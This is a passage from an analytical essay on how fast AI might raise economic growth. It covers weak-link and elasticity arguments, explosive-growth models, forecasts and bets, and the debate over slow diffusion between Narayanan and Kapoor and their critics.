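If x and y are both 1, output is 1. If AI then doubles x while y stays the same, output rises to 1.33. A tenfold increase in x raises output to 1.82, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. As x grows without bound, 1/x approaches zero and output approaches 2. This limit is the same as in the essay example, even though people can now partly replace one task with the other.

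The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of two, where one task easily replaces the other, a hundredfold increase in x would raise output about 30-fold, and output would have no upper limit as x grew. The economists who make this argument think the elasticity is below one for most broad categories of work. For example, farmers became vastly more productive over the past two centuries, but people did not want vastly more food, so farming's share of spending shrank and other work came to matter more for growth.

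William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), five years before ChatGPT. In their model, essential tasks that are hard to improve determine growth, so growth can stay steady even with extensive automation. They also found that growth could speed up without limit if machines did every task, so both sides of the later debate could cite the paper.

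Charles Jones has since developed the idea under the name "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he gives the example of matrix inversion, a standard calculation. Computers do it very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. In the version published that summer, he adds that American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and that it might grow by more than 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all weak links. He still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of modern times and is likely to change the economy profoundly over several decades. Anthropic approached Jones about a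 job after he had finished the article, and he has worked there on leave from Stanford since the end of June 2026.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimated how past automation had affected growth. They found that machines' productivity had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kinds of tasks. Automation raises growth mostly by moving tasks from people, whose productivity improves slowly, to machines, whose productivity improves quickly. But the gain can be small if the task is a small part of the economy. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary of one of their talks, even infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 percent.

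Their forecasts vary widely with the assumed pace of automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites a projection from their paper that AI makes output 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion becomes detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor calls even that scenario too slow and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows.

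The historical record is good evidence that automating a few tasks does not transform an economy, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI will automate the rest. Each earlier machine did a narrow set of jobs, and engineers had to design a new one for the next set. If one AI system can learn many jobs, automation might spread through the remaining tasks much faster than it did in the data Jones and Tonetti used. Weak links would still hold growth back, but for a shorter time.

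### Quiggin on cheap computing

The economist John Quiggin made a closely related argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2005), a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil predicted that computers would soon far exceed human reasoning and that this would change almost everything about human life. Quiggin thought the book contained a good deal of nonsense, but he took its appeal to Moore's Law seriously. If computing power doubles every two years, it increases about a thousandfold in 20 years, and Quiggin asked how that would affect the economy.

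He thought computers might keep doing mostly the same things, but very fast and almost for free. Their contribution to growth would then decline toward zero, and the rest of the economy would continue as usual. Alternatively, digital technology might take over more and more of what people produce, as it already had in photography and music, so that a growing part of the economy would improve as fast as computers. This had happened in telecommunications, where, by Quiggin's figures, productivity growth was 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then jumped to 70 percent a year around 1990 for the kinds that engineers could digitize.

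Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how much more of it people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computing and spend 41 percent more on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less. After ten halvings, spending would be 32 times as high in the first case and 97 percent lower in the second. Growth would continue at its usual rate only if the elasticity stayed very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. At the time he thought it was slightly above one.

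The weak-links argument depends on nearly the same condition. An elasticity below one means that a technology loses economic importance as it becomes cheaper, which is how unlimited software can add only 2 percent to GDP. But Quiggin treated the elasticity as an open question. In a fuller review that October, *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin (2005) wrote that he was unconvinced that Kurzweil's singularity was near, but would not rule out unprecedented growth, and that even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

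One reader of Quiggin's blog pointed out that the elasticity of demand for computing depends on what computers can do. If they can take over almost everything, demand will turn out to be elastic, so estimates from a period when they could do less may not apply later. Quiggin had also suggested that many problems might resemble weather forecasting, where each small improvement requires far more computing than the last, and that this might keep the elasticity near one. Another reader showed that he had got the mathematics of such problems wrong. Quiggin conceded the error, which did not affect his main argument.

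Quiggin reissued the review on October 19, 2026, as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), after reading an essay by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas on Brad DeLong's blog and realizing that he had sketched the relevant analysis 21 years earlier. In a second reissue on November 29, he applied the elasticity to tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for use. Tokens were becoming much cheaper and people were buying many more of them, but he was not sure that demand would grow fast enough to pay for the new data centers. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others alone. He cited a chart that appeared to show spending on tokens leveling off.

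A few months of flat spending are weak evidence about the long-run elasticity of demand. Firms need time to reorganize their work before they can use much more AI, so demand usually responds less at first than later. Elasticity also describes how demand responds when the same product becomes cheaper. When a new model can do a job that no earlier model could do at any price, demand can jump even if the price of a token stays the same.

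### The case for explosive growth

Economists and AI researchers usually define "explosive" growth as a 30 percent annual rise in world output, about ten times the historical rate. At that pace the world economy would double every two to three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's skeptical paper *The limits to explosive growth* traces the definition to two influential reports, Tom Davidson's for Open Philanthropy in 2021 and a later one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In the debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu defended the possibility of explosive growth and Clancy doubted it.

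Much of the case follows from the same formula that produces the bottleneck. Suppose there are many equally important tasks instead of two, and the elasticity is still one half. If AI makes half of the tasks free, output doubles, as before. If it makes 90 percent of them free, output rises tenfold, because the remaining tasks make up only a tenth of the original work. Those figures assume that people whose tasks have been automated then do nothing. If, in the 90 percent case, they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many people doing it, and output rises another tenfold, to 100 times its original level.

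| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Output if workers do not move | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

As the automated share of tasks approaches one, output increases without limit even though the elasticity is below one. The remaining tasks therefore limit the size of the economy, but that limit rises as people automate more of them. The speed of automation then determines the growth rate. Going from zero to 90 percent automation over a century would mean average growth of about 4.7 percent a year, while doing so in 15 years would mean about 36 percent.

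The table overstates growth in some ways. Automated tasks are not free, since they require chips, electricity and often robots. Workers also cannot always change occupations. A laid-off accountant may be unable to become a nurse, and may take a long time to become an electrician. But the table also leaves out two effects that could make growth faster.

The first concerns capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. At present, a country that keeps adding machines without adding workers gets less and less from each new machine, because there are too few workers to operate them all. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, doubling the number of machines would double output. Suppose that every $100 of capital produced $40 a year, that its owners reinvested half of this, and that $5 of the capital wore out. Capital and output would both grow by 15 percent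 a year, even without new inventions.

The second effect comes from research. In a simple model, the growth rate of technology equals research effort divided by the difficulty of finding new ideas, and this difficulty increases as technology advances:

growth rate of technology = R / A^β,

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, R can grow only about as fast as the number of researchers, so growth tends to slow as A rises. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and that better technology supplies proportionally more of it, so that R rises in step with A. If β is less than one, research effort outpaces the difficulty, and each advance makes the next one come faster. If β is more than one, growth still slows down. Automating research is therefore not enough by itself to cause an explosion,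 and the outcome depends on a number that nobody knows very well for the economy as a whole. Slow physical experiments could also hold research back, as in the earlier test-tube example.

Epoch AI combined several of these effects in a model called GATE. *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch's account of the results, reports that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent would require AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The researchers had expected explosive growth eventually but were surprised by how early it began. Based on the simple table, one reason may be that automating 30 percent of tasks would double output if workers moved freely. An economy that did this within four years would grow by about 20 percent a year. That growth would last only while automation continued, unless capital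 and research sustained it afterward.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's economic research group, modeled the years from 2026 to 2030 and produced a similar range of results. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In that scenario, almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because displaced workers have to find jobs in other occupations, and labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The median American surveyed for the paper expected an outcome between the two, with GDP 8 percent higher by 2030.

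Jones argues that weak links will probably delay fast growth, but has also helped build a model in which growth reaches 15 percent within four years. These scenarios are compatible because they assume different speeds of automation. A sudden jump to a much higher level of output can bring a few years of very fast growth, even if the remaining weak links later slow growth.

Someone can believe AI will cause explosive growth and still have long timelines. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to build AI that can act independently over long periods. Erdil's reasons for long timelines are therefore partly about abilities, and he accepts the economic model of explosive growth that many other skeptics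 reject.

Some economists think rapid change is possible. Guggenheim reports in *AI's economic reckoning* that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a 2026 statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, among them Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke. The statement said this could happen within ten years if AI became radically more powerful, but gave no probability.

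### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

On September 9, 2026, Moll and Imas published *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the essay that reminded Quiggin of his old review. They answered "Probably not", although Imas is the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and both describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they argue that annual growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 or 5 percent is a much more reasonable expectation.

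These economists were responding to very high growth figures from current and former staff of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s.

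Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it doesn't rule out fast growth. A hundredfold increase seems absurd partly because nothing like it has happened before, and the two sides disagree about whether AI differs from earlier technologies.

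They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. An ordinary textbook model can produce it with parameters that seem innocuous, for the reasons given above. But such a model needs five assumptions to hold at once, and Moll and Imas doubt that they will:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI can produce, instead of shifting their spending to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or services that they want from a person.
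- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the value it creates.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second assumption is the weak-links argument applied to what people buy. If AI makes legal documents almost free but a family spends the savings on childcare provided by a person, the cheap documents soon contribute little to growth. The third is an objection the simple models above leave out. People who lose their wages can't buy much, and a company that expects weak sales may not build a new factory.

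The list is a persuasive argument against confidence in fast growth, but it probably makes fast growth look less likely than it is. The assumptions are not independent. If AI automated research quickly, for example, it would be more likely to automate other work quickly too. Double-digit growth also does not always require all five assumptions. In the Anthropic scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with less than half of cognitive work automated, and an economy whose machines can build more machines might grow quickly without explosive technological progress.

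Moll has also bet against explosive growth, on terms agreed in mid-August and reported in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He put up $40,000 and Andrew Ho put up $200,000. They win unless real US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, an ordinary recovery from a recession would not count. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up a combined $60,000 on the other side. At those stakes, the bet favors them only if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent.

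Moll and Ho could win the bet even if growth is transformative. Growth of 12 percent a year would easily count as transformative and would refute the expectation of 4 or 5 percent, but they would still collect the money. The stakes show that the fast-growth side needed favorable odds, so its members may themselves think a 15 percent year before 2034 is less likely than not.

Such disagreements have lasted for years, even when researchers gave people incentives to find common ground. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting assumptions. Someone who starts from 150 years of growth at about 2 percent needs very strong evidence to forecast 20 percent, while those who start from a model of an economy in which machines can do everything need strong evidence that something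 will prevent rapid growth.

### If AI could do every task

If AI and robots could do every task that people do, just as cheaply, Acemoglu's estimate would be wrong, since it assumes that AI affects less than 5 percent of output. His formula would also be a poor guide, because it was never meant for a change that large. Quiggin's low-impact scenario would fail too. He wrote in November 2026 that if superintelligent agents became a reality, AI would grow so fast that it would take over the economy.

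The weak-links argument would also be much weaker under full automation, because it depends on people still having to do some of the work. In one of Jones and Tonetti's long-run scenarios, everything is automated and output eventually becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, but nothing in their model prevents explosive growth once the last weak links are gone. If AI could do all cognitive work but robots could not repair a roof or care for a patient, physical work would remain a bottleneck and the argument would still apply.

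Shortages of land, energy and minerals would remain, because AI that can do a task still needs the materials for it. It is uncertain how soon these shortages would slow growth. AI might find ways to use much less of these resources, as engineers have often done, and an economy could grow many times larger before it reached firm physical limits. The risk of cyberattacks that worries Moll and Imas would also remain and might become more serious. Jones similarly argues that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks, because damaging a single link, such as the financial system, can cause enormous harm.

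Some services might also stay scarce even after full automation, because customers want a person to provide them. Imas discusses this "relational sector" in *What remains scarce after AGI* (Imas and Trammell, 2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. For example, some concertgoers will still pay to hear a human violinist even if a robot can play better. If people spent most of their income on such services, measured growth could stay modest, because a violinist can't play ten times as many small concerts a year. Everything else would be almost free by then, so AI might change people's lives more than the Industrial Revolution did and still not meet a definition of transformative AI based on productivity.

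If wages collapsed, ownership and policy would determine who bought the output. The people who owned the machines could still invest their income in more of them, and governments could tax that income and give money to everyone else. If neither happened, growth might stall because of political and financial choices that more capable AI would not settle.

Finally, diffusion would still take time even if AI could do everything, not least because companies would have to build enough chips and robots.

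## 2025: Slow adoption becomes the central argument

In 2025 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made slow diffusion their main reason for expecting AI to change the economy over decades. They were best known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and book about AI products that did not work as advertised. Their new argument would hold even if AI failed at nothing, and they accepted that its abilities would probably keep growing. That year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel blamed AI's small effect so far on an ability that the models still lacked, and he came to regard slow diffusion as an excuse.

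### A speed limit at every stage

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject the idea that it resembles a new species with a will of its own, and they count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They argue that a new AI ability has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy, and that different obstacles limit the speed of each stage.

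Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. During diffusion, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt to them. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan gave each stage its own measure and limits on how fast it can proceed.

| Stage | How to measure progress | What limits its speed |
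|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation (products) | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | Unreliability and the work of fitting a model to a real task |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Success at one stage may be a poor predictor of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Researchers can easily test a model on sorting legal requests by area of law, because that task has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession much more, but this ability is harder to test because a filing has no single right answer.

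AI methods may be advancing more slowly than the growth in research suggests. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to follow fashion, and for decades they neglected the neural networks behind today's models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. They think economic effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so their conclusion does not depend on this argument.

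Innovation is slow when developers can't practice safely. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. But the process took more than two decades, because nobody could safely put thousands of half-trained cars on the road. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every traffic death. A fleet of 100 test cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need 16 years to drive that far.

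Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in less dangerous work. Customers will not tolerate thousands of mistakes from a travel-booking agent while it learns, so its developers have to close the gap between its capability and its reliability. Researchers began to measure the two separately in early 2026. Much of what a company's staff know is also unwritten, and the company may not want to share the rest with an AI developer. Some of this learning may therefore have to happen one organization at a time.

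Adoption is likely to be slowest where a mistake can ruin someone's life. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and others had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the technology behind language models. They attribute this largely to safety, since it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation. Another reason is probably that complex models often predict people's behavior little better than simple ones, so an agency that kept its old formula may have lost little accuracy.

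### Electric motors and steam engines

Their main historical evidence is the economist Paul David's study of electrification. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had spread widely but had barely raised measured productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work, and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people. They had to experiment to learn how to do this.

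Britain's gains from steam were also slow to arrive. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

Some causes of these delays don't apply to AI. A mill owner with a working steam engine had good reason to wait until it wore out, and a town couldn't electrify until a power company had run cables to it. An office that adopts AI usually has computers and an internet connection already. But it still has to decide who checks the AI's work, who answers for its mistakes and what the staff should do instead, and the history of factories suggests that such decisions can take many years. The precedent is therefore good evidence of a delay, but weak evidence that it will last 40 years.

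### A disappointing model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Max Read wrote in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* that many users seemed bored or annoyed by it. One user wrote on Reddit that they felt much less worried about superintelligence. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded that September with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thought disappointment with GPT-5 was a bad reason to agree with them. They expected AI's effects to be slow because people and institutions take time to adapt, not because its abilities would "hit a wall". They also thought an impressive new model should not count against their view. They regarded GPT-5 as a success of product design, because it chose automatically when to use a slower model that reasons at length. Such models had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, but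 fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

The guide also corrected some impressions the title had given. Normal technologies can have large effects that nobody predicts, and chatbots had already surprised most observers by becoming companions and feeding some users' delusions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. They restated their thesis as a causal claim that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

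They admit that many readers will find this thesis almost tautological. An AI system that nobody uses obviously changes little, but that doesn't mean adoption will take decades instead of years. That claim depends on evidence from history and from current use of AI. They don't count new models as evidence for or against it, so only data on adoption can test it.

A few of their claims are still about ability. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

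### Faster than electricity?

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Scott Alexander and others from the group replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Alexander and colleagues argue that the keenest users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone without asking anyone. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. They think this is possible because language models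 are general and somewhat humanlike, so lawyers can consult one much as they would a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months, and the next 100 million apparently took about a year. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In another survey, only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The large gap suggests that the surveys used different questions or reached different kinds of doctor. Neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

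Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about the whole workforce in their original essay. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If AI made people 25 percent more productive during those hours, it raised overall labor productivity by only 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

Hours of use can also be a poor measure of importance. Alexander and colleagues mention reports that a chatbot may have suggested the formula behind American tariffs in 2025, though the government denied this. If it did, one short session affected world trade. Alexander and colleagues care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies are skilled users who face little regulation. Recursive self-improvement would need only a few laboratories, which is a serious problem for an argument based on average adoption.

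Comparisons with earlier technologies also depend on which ones people choose. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that generative AI reached American adults faster than the personal computer did, but adds that a computer cost much more and that its owners may have used it more heavily. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, argues that search engines, social media and smartphones are closer precedents, and that they spread in years rather than decades. These are good precedents for how fast people start to use AI, but worse ones for how fast firms redesign their work around it, since most firms did not have to do that for social media.

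### Could AI help install itself?

AI might also spread faster because, unlike an electric motor, it can help people adopt it. Alexander and colleagues expect very capable systems to help cut through bureaucracy and retrofit factories. They also question whether the slow development of driverless cars shows a lasting limit on the pace of progress. They think AI took decades to learn to drive, while teenagers take a few months, mainly because it learned much less than a person does from each mile of driving. If AI gets better at learning from limited experience, the loop between products and data will speed up.

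Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't overcome external limits. They are probably right about limits on what an agent is permitted to do, but wrong about some of the others. In the earlier insurance example, a better agent could write the software that connects it to the old claims database and train the staff. It might also make so few mistakes that the insurer stopped reviewing most files. But if a regulator required a person to sign every refusal, the agent could not remove that requirement by improving, although it might help the insurer lobby for a new rule.

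Programming shows how quickly this can change a claim about products. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that advances in general AI methods did not remove the need for people to write the surrounding software. A social media company's recommendation system, for example, may need a million lines of ordinary code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this claim is already false, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. The million lines may still be necessary even if AI writes them, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depended on that work staying slow and expensive, and it has become much faster.

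### Is "normal" the right word?

Some critics accept that diffusion may be slow but reject the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption reveals something about institutions but very little about the technology. Earlier tools helped people think, but AI may do the thinking for them, which would be a new kind of change even if it took 50 years.

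This objection is mostly correct, but it only slightly weakens the forecast. Narayanan told the World Bank that most future work would consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and compared this to how the Industrial Revolution redefined work. He and Kapoor therefore seem to expect transformative AI, or something close to it, and to disagree with their critics mainly about when it will come and whether people will stay in control.

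### Patel on learning from experience

In a June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), Patel disputed the view that existing AI could transform the economy even if progress stopped. He did not think stodgy managers were keeping it out of large companies. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his own podcast, which had lengthened his timelines. The models could tidy transcripts or pick clips for social media, but he rated their work five out of ten, and it did not improve with practice.

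Patel blames the lack of continual learning. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. Similarly, a model may adapt to a user's taste during a long session, but it loses most of this when the session ends, and a written summary leaves out too much. Patel's human editors improved because they noticed and remembered many small things about his audience.

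He estimated that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032. After that he expected very rapid change, because copies of a model could pool what they learned in millions of jobs.

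The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that some extra training would probably fix the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. If so, Patel's difficulties were partly a failure of what Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation. Greenblatt also thought Patel exaggerated the role of learning. In programming, mid-2025 agents fell behind people who had three hours for a task, usually because the agents got confused or planned badly.

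### Hiring a skilled immigrant

Patel went further that December in another essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. One heading is "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities", where "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse. Patel thought people used slow diffusion to explain away the fact that models could not yet do most valuable work.

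Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI will be able to fit into an economy immediately, in the same way that skilled and experienced immigrants do. Patel adds that AGI would be easier to hire than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a company that had found a good AI worker could start another copy of it.

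Suppose the insurer in the earlier example hires an experienced claims adjuster from abroad. The adjuster costs $40 per claim, and for the first few months a senior colleague reviews every file for another $30. Over that time the adjuster learns the database, finds out which contractor pads every estimate and stops making beginner's mistakes. The reviews then end, and the cost per claim falls from $70 to $40. An AI agent that never learns still costs $43 per claim in its fiftieth month, the same as in its first, because the insurer has to keep checking all its work. If the agent learned as well as the adjuster, the insurer could stop those checks too, which would cut the cost to $13 per claim, and would then use copies of the agent at every desk.

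This is a strong argument against the view that firms would wait decades to buy AI that was as good as a person. Firms hire strangers all the time, and few would ignore a saving of $27 per claim. The argument also suggests that much of what people call integration cost is the cost of making up for what a model can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. They see this as the ordinary work of adoption, but Patel could reply that firms don't need a team of outside engineers to put a skilled new employee to work.

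The comparison between AI and skilled immigrants is weaker as an argument that the whole economy would change quickly. Skilled immigrants often don't integrate immediately. Rules can delay even capable workers, and a foreign surgeon who has performed thousands of successful operations may spend years requalifying. Laws and contracts also establish who is responsible for an employee's mistakes, but they are much less clear about mistakes made by AI. Replacing all the adjusters in a department means redesigning it, whereas adding one hardly changes it. Economies absorb immigrants fairly smoothly partly because few arrive relative to the existing workforce.

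Patel's best evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. AI companies earned about four orders of magnitude less, so he concludes that their models are nowhere near as capable as those workers. But revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, because the price cuts Marcus predicted would pass much of AI's value to customers.

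Patel also defended people who change their definition of AGI as AI improves. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have felt certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Since it could not, he concluded that knowledge work requires more than he had realized. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years and actual AGI to arrive within a decade or two.

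### Erdil and Besiroglu's missing abilities

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also thought that models lacked important abilities. They had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In April 2025, Erdil explained to Patel why he expected remote work to be fully automated in 2045. Besiroglu expected it perhaps five years sooner.

Besiroglu reasoned from the pace of past progress. In about ten years AI had mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning, or roughly one major ability every three years. Over the same period, the computing power used to train the largest models had risen by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or about three for each ability. Besiroglu thought it could rise by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. At the old rate, that would be enough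 for only one more major ability, and he named several that might be missing, including acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks.

Counting abilities this way is very imprecise, because someone could divide the same decade into two advances or ten. But Besiroglu gave examples of what would change his mind, including a model that could finish a new video game for which it had no guides or other training data, and annual revenue of about $500 billion at OpenAI.

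*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) relies more on revenue. Erdil estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely, and assumes that AI will have automated all of it when AI revenue reaches that amount. Sales at the chipmaker Nvidia would get there in seven or eight years if they kept growing exponentially. But Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and assumes the growth rate will fall by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling took one year, the seventh would take about eight and a half, and all seven would take 26 years.

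This result depends heavily on the $20 trillion. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, revenue would have to double only about four times, which would take about seven years even with the same slowdown. Erdil answers that AI workers will not be cheap at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but by his estimate they were less than ten times faster at the research tasks that agents did in 2025. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, which he considers a reasonable point for AI's work to overtake people's.

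Erdil estimates the total revenue of AI companies in early 2025 at the low tens of billions of dollars. Remote workers' wages are closer to 1,000 times that amount than to Patel's figure of 10,000 times, but his argument is almost as strong with the smaller gap.

Both men also doubted that AI research alone would soon cause an explosion in abilities. Erdil thought the need for large computing experiments and real-world data would hold it back, though he admitted these arguments were "not very strong". Besiroglu said calling the coming change an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because farming, transport, law, finance and cities had to change as well. They therefore combined an argument about missing abilities with one about the rest of the economy.

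### Cowen on people as the bottleneck

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) bases his argument entirely on the rest of the economy. He states that none of his reasons involve pessimism about AI's abilities. He guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point.

Cowen expects inefficient industries that adopt AI slowly, many of them run or subsidized by government, to become a larger share of the economy, for the reasons Baumol gave. He also makes a version of the weak-links argument, that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve them. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he adds energy, data, slow institutions and "human stupidity" as bottlenecks.

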